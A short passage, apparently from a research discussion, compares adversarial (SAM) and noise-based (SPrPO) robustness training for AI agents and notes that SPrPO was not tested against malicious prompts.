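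SAM is the only adversarial method in the table, and it made the agent less robust than ordinary training did. Training collapsed when SAM was as strong as SPrPO's noise, so the table shows a weaker version. Miyato and colleagues found the opposite on film reviews, where adversarial perturbations helped far more than random ones. An agent that keeps failing gets no reward to learn from, whereas a classifier that does badly still has the correct label for each review.

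SPrPO doesn't replace a learning attacker. Wang and colleagues tested it against noise and compression, but not against malicious prompts. Random noise in an agent's channels also gives the agent no practice at distinguishing the user's instructions from someone else's.
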